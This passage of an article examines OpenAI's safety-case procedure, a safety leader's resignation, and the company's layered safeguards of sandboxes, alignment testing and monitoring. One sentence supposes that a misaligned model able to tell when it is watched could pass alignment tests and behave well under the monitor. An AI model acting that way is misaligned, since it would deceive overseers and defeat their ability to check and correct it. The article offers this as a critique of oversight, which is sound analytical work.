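They addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to have access to the safety cases. The committee is not known to have responded publicly.

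Robinson's criticism was more general. He concluded that the main problem was OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company, and 爱范儿 adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He had thus produced much of the paperwork outsiders used to judge OpenAI's safety. OpenAI responded to his criticism by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

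In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson describes OpenAI's approach as trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. Safety cases suit that way of working because whoever writes one has to look for failures in advance, but nuclear operators also answer to regulators who can refuse them permission.

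The essay appeared only five days after the guidelines, so it probably reflects Robinson's experience of the older system more than a judgement of the new one. There is no reported connection between his resignation and the dismissals. The researchers' letter describes an open culture that OpenAI was putting at risk, whereas Robinson describes a culture that was already too hurried to be safe. These accounts could both be true if employees can speak freely but launches go ahead regardless of what they say.

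### No known veto

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a broader account of the company's safeguards, following a model from research to internal use and then public release. During research, the company relies on sandboxes. For internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and large-scale misalignment. The account also covers how the company responds to and discloses incidents.

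This extends the September guidelines, which cover training, to the rest of a model's lifecycle. It also presents the safeguards as layers, where one can catch what another misses. But a misaligned model that can tell when people are watching it might pass the alignment tests and behave well under the monitor.

No completed safety case, dissent report or veto under OpenAI's procedure is publicly known. The company has shown that it can stop training. In August it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest run on hold, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI announced another pause at about the same time as the guidelines. These pauses were costly, and OpenAI deserves credit for them, but they were responses to incidents and worrying test results. There is no sign that anyone stopped a run because its safety case was unconvincing.

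The lack of a known veto is hard to interpret. Training teams may be fixing problems before the leaders see them, as offshore companies did when they expected inspectors to object. The leaders may be approving whatever reaches them, or OpenAI may have used a veto without announcing it. It is also possible that no run has deserved a veto. If one run in 20 deserves a veto and a company carries out ten runs a year, it has about a 60% chance of going a year without a run that deserves one.

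Ten weeks at one company is too little evidence to tell whether the procedure works. The break-ins happened before OpenAI introduced the procedure, so they are not evidence against it, and nobody knows whether it would have prevented them. The dismissals do not show that safety cases turn into paperwork either, because OpenAI might have dismissed the same people if it had used checklists. The episode does show that a developer can write dissent and vetoes into its procedures while its own safety researchers disagree with it about how freely they may speak.

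OpenAI could provide better evidence without revealing technical secrets. It could report how many safety cases its leaders sent back, how often a dissent report led the team to change a run, and whether the dissenters still work at the company. The best opportunity to provide this evidence is when a paused run restarts, since the guidelines apply to continued runs as well as new ones. By then, OpenAI should have a document explaining what changed and someone who was asked to disagree with it.
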